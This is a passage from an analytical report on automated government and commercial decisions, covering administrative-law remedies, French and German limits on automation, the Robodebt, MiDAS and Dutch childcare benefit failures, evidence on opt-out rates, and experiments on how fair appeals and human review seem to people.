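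Most people depend instead on administrative law, the rules that public bodies must follow when they decide about someone. Suppose that a US state stops Marta Ruiz's benefit of $400 a month because its software has credited her with another Marta Ruiz's wages. Administrative law typically gives her:

- notice that the benefit will stop;
- reasons, such as wages from a named employer;
- a hearing, at which she can say that she has never worked there;
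- an appeal to a tribunal, which can replace the decision with the right one;
- judicial review, in which a court asks whether the agency acted lawfully.

A successful appeal usually corrects only Marta's case. A court can also rule that the agency's method was unlawful, which may help everyone the agency treated the same way.

### How much procedure must come before a cut

A hearing would help Marta most before her payments stop. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state ended welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it declined to extend that requirement to disability benefits and set out the test that American courts still use.

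George Eldridge had been receiving disability benefits when the agency sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctors and concluded that he was no longer disabled. He disagreed in writing, and the agency stopped the payments. Instead of using the agency's appeal procedure, he sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing first. The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
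- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive people of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The Court thought that disability benefits, which do not depend on a person's means, were less vital than welfare. It also thought that doctors' reports were fairly reliable evidence and that holding a hearing before every cut would be expensive. It ruled that a hearing afterwards was enough, since people who won would get full back payment.

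The two sides also disagreed about reversal rates, much as patients and insurers do today. Hearings reversed 58.6% of the decisions appealed that far, but only 3.3% of all denials. The Court treated neither figure as decisive. It acknowledged that more than a year could pass between a cut and the decision after a hearing.

Marta has a stronger case than Eldridge on the first two factors. If her benefit is for people with little money, her interest is close to the one in *Goldberg*. Matching wages to people by name is also much less reliable than a doctor's report, and one phone call could expose the mistake.

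The third factor depends on how the agency arranges its checks. Suppose it makes 1,000 automated cuts of $400 a month and 120 are wrong. If officials checked every case beforehand at $40 each and caught half of the errors, the agency would spend $40,000, or $667 for each of the 60 wrong cuts it prevented. If it also kept paying everyone for an additional month during the checks, it would pay $352,000 to the 880 people whose benefits it was right to cut. Unless it recovered that money, each error it prevented would cost about $6,500. The agency can avoid most of this expense by running the software a month earlier.

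A person who appeals and wins after four months gets $1,600 in back payment, perhaps too late to pay her rent. A person who never appeals loses $4,800 over a year. The Court treated back payment as a reason not to require an earlier hearing, but only people who appeal can receive it. That reason is weak when only 5% of affected people appeal, as in the simple model.

### French and German limits on automated decisions

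French law used to forbid fully automated administrative decisions (Lanna, 2026, *France*). In 2018 parliament allowed them under certain conditions, and a group of senators asked the Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect, to strike the change down. They argued that officials would stop judging individual situations, and that self-learning software might apply rules that nobody knew.

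The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* upheld the law, but set out strict conditions for decisions that rest on an algorithm alone:

- The decision must state that the agency used an algorithm, and the agency must explain its main features on request. If it can't do so without revealing a protected secret, the algorithm may not decide alone.
- People must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not rely solely on the algorithm when it decides the appeal.
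- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.
- The agency must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm handled her case. Software that revises its own rules without the agency's control and approval may not decide alone.

Three of these conditions rule out full automation outright when the algorithm is secret, uses sensitive data or can revise its own rules. The secrecy condition is also stricter than the Dun & Bradstreet ruling is for private companies, because a French agency that wants to keep its algorithm secret must put an official in charge of the decision. Since July 2020, a fully automated French decision that does not mention the algorithm has been void.

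The conditions don't apply if an official takes part in the decision, so it matters how much the official actually contributes. A report published by Vie publique, a French government information site, questions how meaningful human involvement is in decisions that agencies describe as only partly automated.

Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. An agency has discretion if it may choose between several lawful outcomes. It has a margin of appreciation if courts largely accept its assessment, as they do with many exam grades.

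Few decisions have met this test in practice. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name vehicle registration and notices for the broadcasting fee, which German households pay to fund public radio and television. The fee rules, in Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, repeat the condition that there be no discretion or margin of appreciation. Agencies must also consider relevant facts the person provides that the automated procedure would miss, which would include something like Marta's new job contract.

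The German rule has two weaknesses. Scholars tend to regard a breach as a formal error, which makes the decision unlawful but not automatically void, and a court may disregard the error. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer point out that some decisions involve no discretion but still require judgement. A law may oblige an agency to refuse a permit if there is a "prevailing public interest", and an algorithm can't easily decide whether there is one. Ferrari Zumbini (2026) thinks the distinction between binding and discretionary decisions no longer works and would sort decisions into human, automated and hybrid ones. This would at least cover decisions in which officials follow a computer's recommendation, which section 35a does not.

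Bavaria dropped the German restriction in its own 2022 law. The law requires agencies to check their algorithms regularly and to offer non-digital advice, information and hearings. People dealing with a Bavarian agency can therefore talk to a person, but they have no guarantee that a person will decide their case.

Legal limits may affect the use of software less than lawmakers hope. Infantino (2025), in *Automating Administrative Decisions in Europe and the United States*, found that the rules and the rates of adoption both varied widely but had little connection to each other. Agencies can also use automation to help people who would never have applied, and an opt-out is of little use to someone who receives money she didn't know she could claim. Austria pays family allowance without an application in some cases, and a draft published by the Austrian Parliament would give fully automated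 procedures a general legal basis, partly to make it easier for people to get what the state owes them.

### Why the best-documented cases are failures

Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's unemployment fraud system and the Dutch childcare benefits affair are among the best-documented cases of automated government decision-making because they failed. We can't use them to estimate how often automated decisions go wrong, because systems that work, such as a reliable vehicle registration system, don't prompt public inquiries. Nor can we conclude from them that software does worse than officials, since a fair comparison would have to include schemes that officials ran badly by hand. Failures that harmed only a few people, or people who never found a lawyer, are probably missing from the record.

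None of the three programmes offered an opt-out, so whether one would have helped must be inferred from how each programme reached its decisions.

### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's welfare agency looked for overpayments dating back to the financial year 2010–11. Benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax office usually held only annual figures. The software divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, unless they supplied contrary evidence.

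Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then stopped work to study and received a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights. Under an illustrative rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. She earned nothing while she studied, so she was entitled to the full payment each fortnight. Averaging her earnings over all 26 fortnights gives her an income of A$1,000 in each and cuts her entitlement to A$50. The agency then claims 13 times A$450, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

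Peter Whiteford, a policy scholar who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year. The assumption fits students especially poorly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He also found averaging inconsistent with social security policy since the 1980s.

The agency wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), which quoted the responsible minister as saying there were 433,000 victims. The law required the agency to establish that a debt existed, but in practice people had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from employers they had left years earlier. If they could not, the agency kept the averaged figure.

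People could appeal to a tribunal, and some won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points to numerous first-tier rulings against the use of averaging. The first came in March 2017, but the scheme ran until November 2019. The agency complied with the rulings in the individual cases, but first-tier rulings were unpublished and did not bind it in other cases. By not appealing, it avoided a public ruling on the method.

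A test case brought by Deanna Amato ended this practice. The agency had taken her tax refund towards a debt, and she sued in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. In November 2019, shortly before the court made its orders, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. It then conceded that her averaged income could not support the debt. The Conversation reported at the time that officials would still use averaging, but only with additional "proof points". In May 2020 the government promised refunds.

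The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reported in July 2023, more than three years after the practice had stopped. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It revealed that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. A summary by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, notes evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule, despite what ministers had said.

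Robodebt was mainly a failure of policy. The software correctly divided annual income by 26 fortnights, but the law did not allow the agency to use the result as proof of a debt. An opt-out would have helped only if the official who took over the case had used different evidence, because repeating the division would have produced the same debt. Before 2015, compliance officers themselves often got payslips from employers, and dropping that work was one source of the scheme's expected savings.

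A rule like section 35a might have helped more. Calculating a debt involves no discretion, so the rule would have let the agency automate it, but only if a legal provision allowed this. Lawmakers would then have had a chance to ask whether averaging matched the statute. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review, plain explanations, and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It did not recommend a right to opt out.

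### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a system that compared what claimants and employers had reported. When the records disagreed, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, and if she did not answer in time, it could find her guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case. Some discrepancies were false because the system, much like Robodebt, could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, including weeks when she had earned nothing. A fraud finding brought a penalty of up to four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest.

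The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. It had wrongly accused people in 85% of the 40,195 cases that software decided alone, and in 44% of the 22,589 cases with some staff involvement. Human involvement seems to have reduced errors, although staff may have received different kinds of cases, and a 44% rate of false fraud findings is still very bad.

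In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court described what two claimants alleged had happened to them. The agency told one of them, Grant Bauserman, in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund in June 2015. He sued on 9 September 2015. Three weeks later, almost ten months after the original notice, the agency declared its finding void. It eventually returned the money.

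Teddy Broe did not protest at first, because the agency had sent its messages to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The debt grew to more than $8,000. When he wrote to the agency in April 2015, it seized his tax refunds and rejected his appeal as too late. It reversed itself in November, nearly 16 months after the finding.

The claimants also alleged that the questionnaires did not explain why the agency suspected them. Legally, the agency should have had to prove fraud, meaning that the person had misled it on purpose. MiDAS in effect treated a failure to answer as proof, even when the person had never seen the questions.

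Failures of software and policy are hard to separate here. The system misrepresented work by spreading earnings over a quarter. But officials chose to send messages only to an online account and to treat a lack of reply as evidence of intent, and better code would not have changed those choices.

An opt-out would probably have prevented few of the errors. If staff had decided all 40,195 automated cases and still been wrong 44% of the time, they would have made about 16,500 fewer false findings. If only 2% of people had opted out, there would have been about 330 fewer. Many would never have seen the offer, because it would have gone to the same disused account. Governments are also least willing to offer an opt-out where they suspect fraud, and even the 2024 federal memorandum on agency AI excluded such cases from its opt-out. Only a rule that a person must make every fraud finding would have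 protected people like Broe, and the agency accepted such a rule in 2017 to settle a federal lawsuit by claimants and a trade union.

Section 35a probably would not have kept the software out. Establishing intent takes judgement, but once the agency has established intent, it has no choice about the outcome, so a fraud finding may involve no discretion. Critics of the German rule describe this gap.

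### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and later checks whether they were entitled to it. For years, its all-or-nothing rule required parents to repay the whole year's allowance if they could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, or if their paperwork had gaps.

For example, a parent might have childcare costs of €10,000, receive an 80% allowance of €8,000, and be able to prove paying only €1,500 of her own €2,000 share. Her proven costs are €9,500, which would justify an allowance of €7,600. She would repay €400 under a proportionate rule, but the all-or-nothing rule required her to repay the full €8,000.

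From 2013 a self-learning model helped choose which applications to check by giving each a risk score, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. High-scoring applications went to an official who was not told the reasons for the score, as Amnesty International reported in 2021. An official in that position can easily defer to the score. The authority also pursued groups of parents without using the model. In one investigation it stopped the allowances of several hundred families because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud, without first establishing that each family had done anything wrong.

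Parents had to prove their entitlement, often without knowing which document was missing. The authority treated many of them as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which disqualified them from an ordinary repayment plan. Families lost savings, jobs and homes. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

Parents could lodge an objection with the authority and then go to court, but the courts mostly did not help. The highest court for these disputes, part of the Council of State, held for years that the statute left no room for partial repayment. Some judges also lacked documents that the authority should have given them. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of the families in the childminding case in August 2017, but the Council of State changed its interpretation only in October 2019, when it held that the authority could reduce the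 repayment based on a parent's circumstances. The authority stopped using the risk model in 2020.

In December 2020, a parliamentary committee found in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also criticised ministers, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

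The model contributed to unequal treatment by selecting some parents for checks partly on the basis of nationality. But the ruinous repayments came from the all-or-nothing rule, which officials applied and judges upheld. An opt-out would have left parents' cases with the same officials. It might have spared some parents a check, but most did not know the model existed. The French and German limits would not have applied, because people formally made the decisions.

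### Appeals, lawsuits and inquiries

In all three countries some people won their own cases while the practice that had harmed them continued.

| Scheme | Early warning | Harmful practice ended | Immediate cause | Main payments to people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Tribunal rulings from March 2017 | November 2019 | Test case in the Federal Court | Refunds of about A$750 million; group settlements of A$112 million in 2021 and A$475 million, agreed in 2025 |
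| Michigan | Federal lawsuit, April 2015 | August 2015, for findings by software alone | The agency's own decision, during litigation | Refunds; group settlement of $20 million, approved in 2024 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Ombudsman's report, August 2017 | October 2019, for the all-or-nothing rule | New interpretation by the Council of State, after pressure from press and parliament | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent |

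Appeals did not stop Robodebt because each one concerned a single debt. An agency that loses 50 appeals and collects 10,000 other debts by the same method still gains money overall, as an insurer does when few patients appeal. If the agency had been required to appeal or stop using a method once a tribunal ruled against that method, income averaging could have ended in 2017, up to 32 months earlier than it did. This rule would have cost much less than any opt-out and protected people who never complained.

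Group litigation can exclude most of the people harmed. The fraud findings affected about 40,000 Michigan workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). A 2019 ruling on filing deadlines limited the possible group to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015 (statement by the State of Michigan, 2022). About 3,000 people eventually shared the settlement, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). They received an average of about $6,700 each before legal costs, more than eight years after Bauserman sued.

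The state had argued that people should use the ordinary appeals procedure instead of suing for damages. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three in 2022. It held that people can claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch already provides an adequate remedy. Ordinary benefit appeals were not an adequate remedy because the claimants objected to losing their property without a fair procedure, not just to a wrong calculation. The dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a right to damages. The ruling gives Michigan agencies a financial reason to offer an effective appeal before they seize property.

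Robodebt's group action covered far more people but brought each of them less. The 2021 settlement came to about A$290 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid, before legal costs and in addition to refunds. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence about what officials had known, and the group's lawyers used it to seek more compensation. The government agreed to the additional A$475 million two years after the Commission reported. An inquiry can get documents that individual claimants would struggle to obtain, though it cannot order refunds or damages.

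Most of these remedies began with people who had the support of legal aid, a union or a journalist. The Conversation credits the Australian outcome to a combination of community activism, journalism, political scrutiny and legal aid. That is a lot for a safeguard to require, and a small agency's 200 wrong cuts a year may never attract such support.

Organisations can sometimes sue before anyone has to prove an individual loss. Civil society groups and a trade union federation did so in the Netherlands over SyRI, a system that combined government data to identify people at higher risk of committing benefit fraud. In February 2020 a district court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the risk model worked, and the government stopped using the system. The state did not routinely tell people that SyRI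 had examined their data, so few of them could have opted out or appealed.

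## Records of how often people opt out and what happens when they do

Even where organisations tell people they can opt out, opt-outs are harder to track than appeals. An insurer or platform has to answer each appeal, so it can usually report how many it received. Someone who opts out may join another queue, and the organisation doesn't have to record it.

California's right to opt out of automated decisions won't bind companies until 1 January 2027, so there are no records of its use yet. The available counts come from related opt-outs, such as those from face scans, marketing lists and data sales. They are a rough guide to how many people use an opt-out when they have one, but they don't measure how often people choose a human decision about credit or work over a software one.

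### The rate missing from California's estimates

Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated what the California Privacy Protection Agency's draft rules would cost. They assumed that between a quarter and all of the 52,326 companies under the state's privacy law would have to comply with the part on automated decisions. Each would need a software developer for four to six hours a day over 60 working days. At $91.14 an hour, that comes to $21,874 to $32,810 per company in the first year. The statewide total averaged $835 million across their scenarios. The developers would extend companies' existing systems for opting out of data sales to cover automated decisions.

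The estimate includes no opt-out rate and no wages for the staff who would decide the cases of people who opt out, so it would be the same if nobody opted out or if half of all customers did. For corrections to data, by contrast, Behnke and colleagues couldn't tell how many companies would receive and deny requests, so they assumed as an upper bound that every company would. They could have dealt with opt-outs similarly by trying a range of rates. They also found no data to value the benefits of the automated-decision rules.

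The California Privacy Protection Agency revised its cost estimates when it narrowed the rules in 2025. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* estimates, based on the agency's own expertise, that 5,233 companies, or 10%, use such technology. The estimated cost fell to $447.7 million over ten years, or about $8,600 per company per year. The agency still gave no opt-out rate, and its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* lists the costs to individuals as "unknown".

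The cost of offering an opt-out depends on how many people use it. Suppose a company makes 50,000 covered decisions a year, and a person needs half an hour to make one by hand. At $42.67 an hour, the wage that Behnke and colleagues used for compliance officers, a 2% opt-out rate would cost about $21,300 a year, and a 10% rate about $106,700. Even the lower figure is more than twice the agency's average for all the automated-decision rules. The company could avoid much of this cost by offering an appeal instead, as section 7221 allows.

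Genest and Williams (2024), consultants hired by the business lobby CalChamber, objected in a memo, *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, that the assessment covered the cost of programming but left out the cost of handling requests and of creating and running a non-automated process for each kind of decision. Their objection seems right, but they did not estimate an opt-out rate either, so their claim that the omitted costs could add billions of dollars is hard to check.

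Genest and Williams also warned that opt-outs could make automated systems less reliable if the people who opt out differ from everyone else. The size of that effect depends on the missing opt-out rate too. Suppose 90% of a lender's applicants would repay, but only 70% of those who opt out would. If 2% opt out, 90.4% of the remaining applicants would repay, which barely changes what the software learns. If 25% opt out, that figure rises to 96.7%, and software trained only on the remaining applicants would greatly overestimate how likely those who opted out are to repay.

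### Opt-outs from data sales and advertising

*Report Concludes AB 566 Threatens California’s Economy, Consumers, Small Businesses* (2025), from the business lobby CalChamber, describes an estimate that California would lose $3.6 billion in advertising spending if 25% of people opted out of personalised advertising. The 25% is an assumption. AB 566, which has since become law, requires web browsers to offer a setting that sends an opt-out signal to every site a person visits. That takes far fewer steps than opting out site by site, so a higher opt-out rate than in the past is plausible, but nobody had observed one when CalChamber published the figure.

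Companies' counts are firmer evidence but are hard to turn into rates. Paramount's *CCPA Metrics 2025* lists 9,456 opt-outs from uses of personal data, compared with 479 requests to delete data and 70 requests to see it. The opt-out count excludes people who opted out through third-party tools. Paramount doesn't say how many visitors could have opted out, so the opt-out rate could be very low or fairly high.

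Comparing the three kinds of request is still useful. Paramount doesn't check where people who opt out live, and it completed their requests in an average of 0.14 days, or just over three hours. Deletions took about 10 days and access requests 19, and Paramount turned some people down because they did not verify their identity in time. Opt-outs, the easiest requests to make, were 20 times as common as deletion requests and 135 times as common as access requests. Friction can't explain all of this gap, because people may also care more about the sale of their data than about seeing a copy.

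The National Law Review's *What percentage do not sell requests do retailers deny each year* reports that large retailers denied an average of 1.7% of requests not to sell data, according to a review of company websites in August 2021. That figure measures how often companies refused these requests, not how many people asked to opt out, but it does show that companies can publish such figures. California requires businesses that handle the data of more than 10 million residents to publish their request counts, and a regulator could require the same for automated decisions.

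### Refusing a face scan at the airport

US airports and airlines use face recognition to compare a traveller with the photo in her passport or on file. A traveller who doesn't want this only has to tell the officer or gate agent, who checks her document by eye instead. But she has to know that she may opt out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2020 that the border agency's notices were sometimes missing or out of date and gave incomplete information about opting out.

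Delta reported in 2019 that fewer than 2% of the roughly 25,000 people a week who passed through its international terminal in Atlanta opted out of face recognition. This figure is a count, but Delta has a commercial interest in the technology. Delta also reported that face recognition saved about two seconds per passenger at boarding. A passenger who opts out therefore loses almost no time, provided the agent knows what to do.

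The manual check may be less accurate than travellers expect. In a 2014 experiment by the psychologist David White and colleagues, Australian passport officers compared photos with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photos that showed somebody else. These errors harm security more than they harm honest travellers. Honest travellers would want to know how often officers wrongly doubt their passports compared with cameras, and which groups of people the cameras fail most.

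A missed match at the gate is also easy to fix, since the agent can look at the passport. Most people therefore risk very little by accepting the scan. A 2% opt-out rate at an airport is weak evidence of what people would do if software were deciding whether to give them a mortgage.

### Asking for another way to apply for a job

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using an automated hiring tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the city's rules don't require the employer to provide one. A candidate can follow the instructions and still be refused, or the employer may fill the job before answering.

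Employers may put the notice on the careers page of their website instead of sending it to each candidate. Wright and colleagues looked for both audits and notices from the 391 employers and found 13 notices. Some of the other 378 employers may not have been required to post one, but candidates can't request an alternative to a tool they don't know about.

Employers don't have to publish how many candidates ask for an alternative, how many get one, or how those candidates fare. Fear is probably a bigger deterrent in hiring than at the airport. A job applicant has to send an awkward request to the people who will choose between her and 200 others, and she may reasonably suspect they will hold it against her. Even a good alternative process would not remove that fear unless the employer kept the request from whoever makes the choice.

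### Feeds and credit offers

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires a feed option without profiling, which typically shows posts in date order or posts that are popular in the user's region. No person chooses these posts, so users who opt out move from one automated system to a simpler one.

How long an opt-out lasts matters as much as how many taps it takes. Facebook and Instagram had been returning users to the profiled feed after they chose the unprofiled one. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to respect the choice. A count of people on the unprofiled feed on a given day would have missed everyone the apps had switched back. The Digital Services Act's transparency reports, which supply the figures on complaints, don't have to include how many people choose the unprofiled feed.

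Whether the simpler feed is worse depends on what the user wants from it. In an experiment during the 2020 US election, published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds in date order. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Someone who values quick entertainment would probably go back to the profiled feed, and this wouldn't mean she had overlooked the option to leave it.

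Prescreened credit offers are the oldest of these cases. US lenders can ask credit bureaus for lists of people who meet certain criteria, such as a minimum score, and send them unsolicited offers. Each letter must explain how to opt out. People can stop the offers for five years by phone or online, but stopping them permanently also requires a signed form. In 2004 the Federal Reserve Board told Congress that about 6% of people with credit files had opted out.

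That 6% is an old figure, but it has a proper denominator. The people it covers had received the notice repeatedly and lost little by opting out, since they could still apply for any loan and their applications would be no slower. A much higher rate seems unlikely for an opt-out that people see once and that puts them in a slower queue.

| Opt-out | Steps for the person | Is the alternative slower or worse? | Rate | Kind of figure |
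|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions, California | Use a link, form or phone number | Unknown until companies offer it | None | Officials made no assumption |
| Personalised advertising, California | Change one browser setting | Less relevant adverts | 25% | Assumption, reported by CalChamber |
| Data uses, Paramount | Use an online tool | Not reported | 9,456 people, share unknown | Count |
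| Face recognition, Delta in Atlanta | Tell the agent | About two seconds slower | Under 2% | Count, 2019 |
| Automated hiring tools, New York City | Find the notice, then ask the employer | Employer may offer none | Employers need not publish it | None required |
| Profiled feeds, EU | Change a setting, perhaps repeatedly | Depends on the user's aims | Platforms need not publish it | None required |
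| Prescreened credit offers, US | Make one call or fill in one form | No slower, but no offers | About 6% | Count, 2004 |

### What a low rate can mean

An opt-out rate alone doesn't show how many people are happy with automated decisions. If 2% of a company's customers opt out, some of the other 98% are surely happy with its software, since an automated decision can be quick and people often have no strong view about how an organisation makes it. Others never saw the notice, gave up on the form, or worried that opting out would count against them.

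Two invented lenders have the same rate for very different reasons.

| Stage | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Noticed the offer | 950 | 300 |
| Of those, wanted a person to decide | 22 | 75 |
| Started to opt out | 21 | 45 |
| Finished | 20 | 20 |

At Lender A, nearly everyone who wanted a person got one. At Lender B, 30 people wanted a person but didn't start, and another 25 gave up partway. If the 700 who missed the notice had the same preferences as the 300 who saw it, another 175 would have wanted a person. In that case, 20 of the 250 people who wanted a person at Lender B got one.

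Each stage needs its own evidence. A lender can find out who noticed the offer by asking a random sample of applicants soon after they apply, and its website logs show how many people started the form and abandoned it. To measure friction, it could show a shorter form to a random half of its applicants. In a similar experiment with cookie banners in 2020, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the opt-out button from the first page, so that refusing took an extra step, raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment had only 40 participants, but the effect is large enough to take seriously.

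Publicity can reveal how many people didn't know about a right or didn't think it worth using. In June 2021, more than a million people in England opted out of sharing their health records for research and planning, after news coverage of a scheme to collect data from family doctors. The right to opt out had existed since 2018. The new scheme also gave people a new reason to object, so not knowing about the right can't explain the whole surge. Still, for many of those people, the low opt-out rate before June was not a sign of contentment.

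Fear is the hardest reason to measure, because applicants who are afraid to opt out have the same records as those who are satisfied. A survey could ask applicants who wanted a person to decide why they didn't opt out. A regulator could also test whether the fear is justified by having underwriters decide comparable files, with a random half marked as opt-outs, and comparing the approval rates. If the marked files were approved less often, the low opt-out rate would partly reflect applicants correctly guessing that opting out would hurt their chances.

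### How good the human alternative is

A person deciding whether to opt out needs to know how long a human decision takes and how often it is wrong. California's notice must describe the alternative process, but it doesn't have to give the usual waiting time or error rate. For example, an applicant could be told that "a member of our team will review your application" but not that the review takes three weeks.

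In the simple model, the value of opting out depended on whether underwriters or software made fewer errors, but none of the California estimates includes an error rate for either. The agency therefore adopted an opt-out, and let an appeal replace it, without evidence on whether people who opted out would get more accurate decisions. That doesn't make the opt-out a mistake, because some people want it for reasons of privacy or principle.

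Speed would be easy to report, since a company knows when an application arrived and when it answered. It should count people who withdrew while waiting, or a slow queue will look better than it is. Accuracy is harder to report because a lender sees whether people repay only if it has lent to them, so it can count bad loans but not wrongful refusals. It could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. That costs money, but lenders already use such tests to check their scoring models and could use them to check their underwriters.

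### What happens to people who do nothing

In every case with a count, most people didn't opt out, so they got the default. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants. If asked, 60 would choose the software and 40 would choose a person. The other 900 would keep whichever default the lender set.

| Rule | 60 who prefer software | 900 who do nothing | 40 who prefer a person | Files for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
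| Opt-out | Software | Software | Person | 40 |
| Opt-in consent | Software | Person | Person | 940 |
| Categorical exclusion | Person | Person | Person | 1,000 |

Opt-in consent and a categorical exclusion treat 940 of the 1,000 people the same way. They differ only for the 60 who want the software. These people may be in a hurry, or may expect a human decision-maker to be prejudiced against them. An opt-out gives a human decision to 4% of applicants and does not protect those who do nothing.

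Retirement saving provides evidence that defaults have effects on this scale. In a 2001 paper, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large US company that had begun to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. They found that 86% of these employees took part, compared with 49% of similar employees who had to sign up themselves. The terms were otherwise the same, and anyone could leave.

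With the simple model's starting error rates, sending the 900 to underwriters by default would prevent 54 wrongful refusals if all of them were eligible, while an opt-out used by 40 would prevent 2.4. If the software made fewer errors than the underwriters, the default would multiply the harm in the same way, which is a good reason to measure the error rates of both before choosing the default.

Opt-in consent may also protect fewer people in practice than the table implies. People can ignore a pension form, but they usually can't finish a loan application without answering the consent question. If the screen offers Marta Ruiz an answer from the software in two minutes or from an underwriter in three weeks, she will probably consent, and so will most people who need the money soon. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, which should rule out the worst versions of this screen. But a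 lender with two underwriters can keep the wait for a human decision long simply by not hiring a third.

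## Experiments and surveys on appeals, human reviewers and the choice of a human

If Marta Ruiz accepts the software's answer to avoid a long wait, the lender's records show only that she consented, not whether she thought the process was fair or whether the underwriter would have read her file correctly. Experiments can address both questions, because researchers decide who gets an appeal or a human reviewer and can use cases whose right answer they already know.

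### What makes a refusal seem fair

Most experiments on appeals measure how fair people think a procedure is. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, paid 267 people online to read about Kim, an invented customer whose loan application a bank had refused. Kim wanted the money for either a house or a holiday, and the researchers varied three features of the process:

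- The bank either gave no explanation, or told Kim how much each factor had counted and what changes would have led to approval.
- The software either decided alone, or passed a case to an employee when it was unsure.
- Kim either had no appeal, could send new information for the same system to reconsider, or could ask a different person to make a completely new decision from the original information.

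Each participant read one of the 24 possible versions and rated statements about it from −3 to 3. Explanations made the information Kim received seem much fairer, and an appeal made the procedure seem fairer. The effect sizes (partial eta squared) were 0.22 and 0.14, so explanations and appeals accounted for 22% and 14% of the variation in those ratings that the other features left unexplained. Psychologists usually call both effects large. Human oversight made no detectable difference, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one.

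Even with an appeal, participants thought that Kim had little say.

| Kim's options after the refusal | Could Kim express a view? (average) | Could Kim influence the result? (average) |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Same system reconsiders, with new information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| A different person decides afresh | −0.65 | −1.30 |

The two appeals got similar ratings for procedural fairness overall, although participants seemed to find the fresh human decision more ethical.

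Two years later, a second experiment found that people do value a human decision-maker. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), 223 people read about a city that used AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In some versions the AI decided whether to send the owner a warning letter, and in others a civil servant decided after looking at the AI's output. Participants rated the combination of AI and civil servant as much more able (effect size 0.32) and more benevolent (0.18) than the AI alone. On average, they still didn't rate the combination as benevolent (−0.49, compared with −1.68 for the AI alone). Higher ratings of ability and integrity went with higher ratings of fairness.

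The human's role probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments' results. Kim's bank involved an employee only when the software was unsure, while the civil servant decided every case. The loan experiment therefore suggests that people are unimpressed by distant human involvement, and gives little support to the idea that they don't care about human involvement. The experiments also used different measures and kinds of decision, so the comparison is only suggestive.

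### Fair treatment and correct decisions

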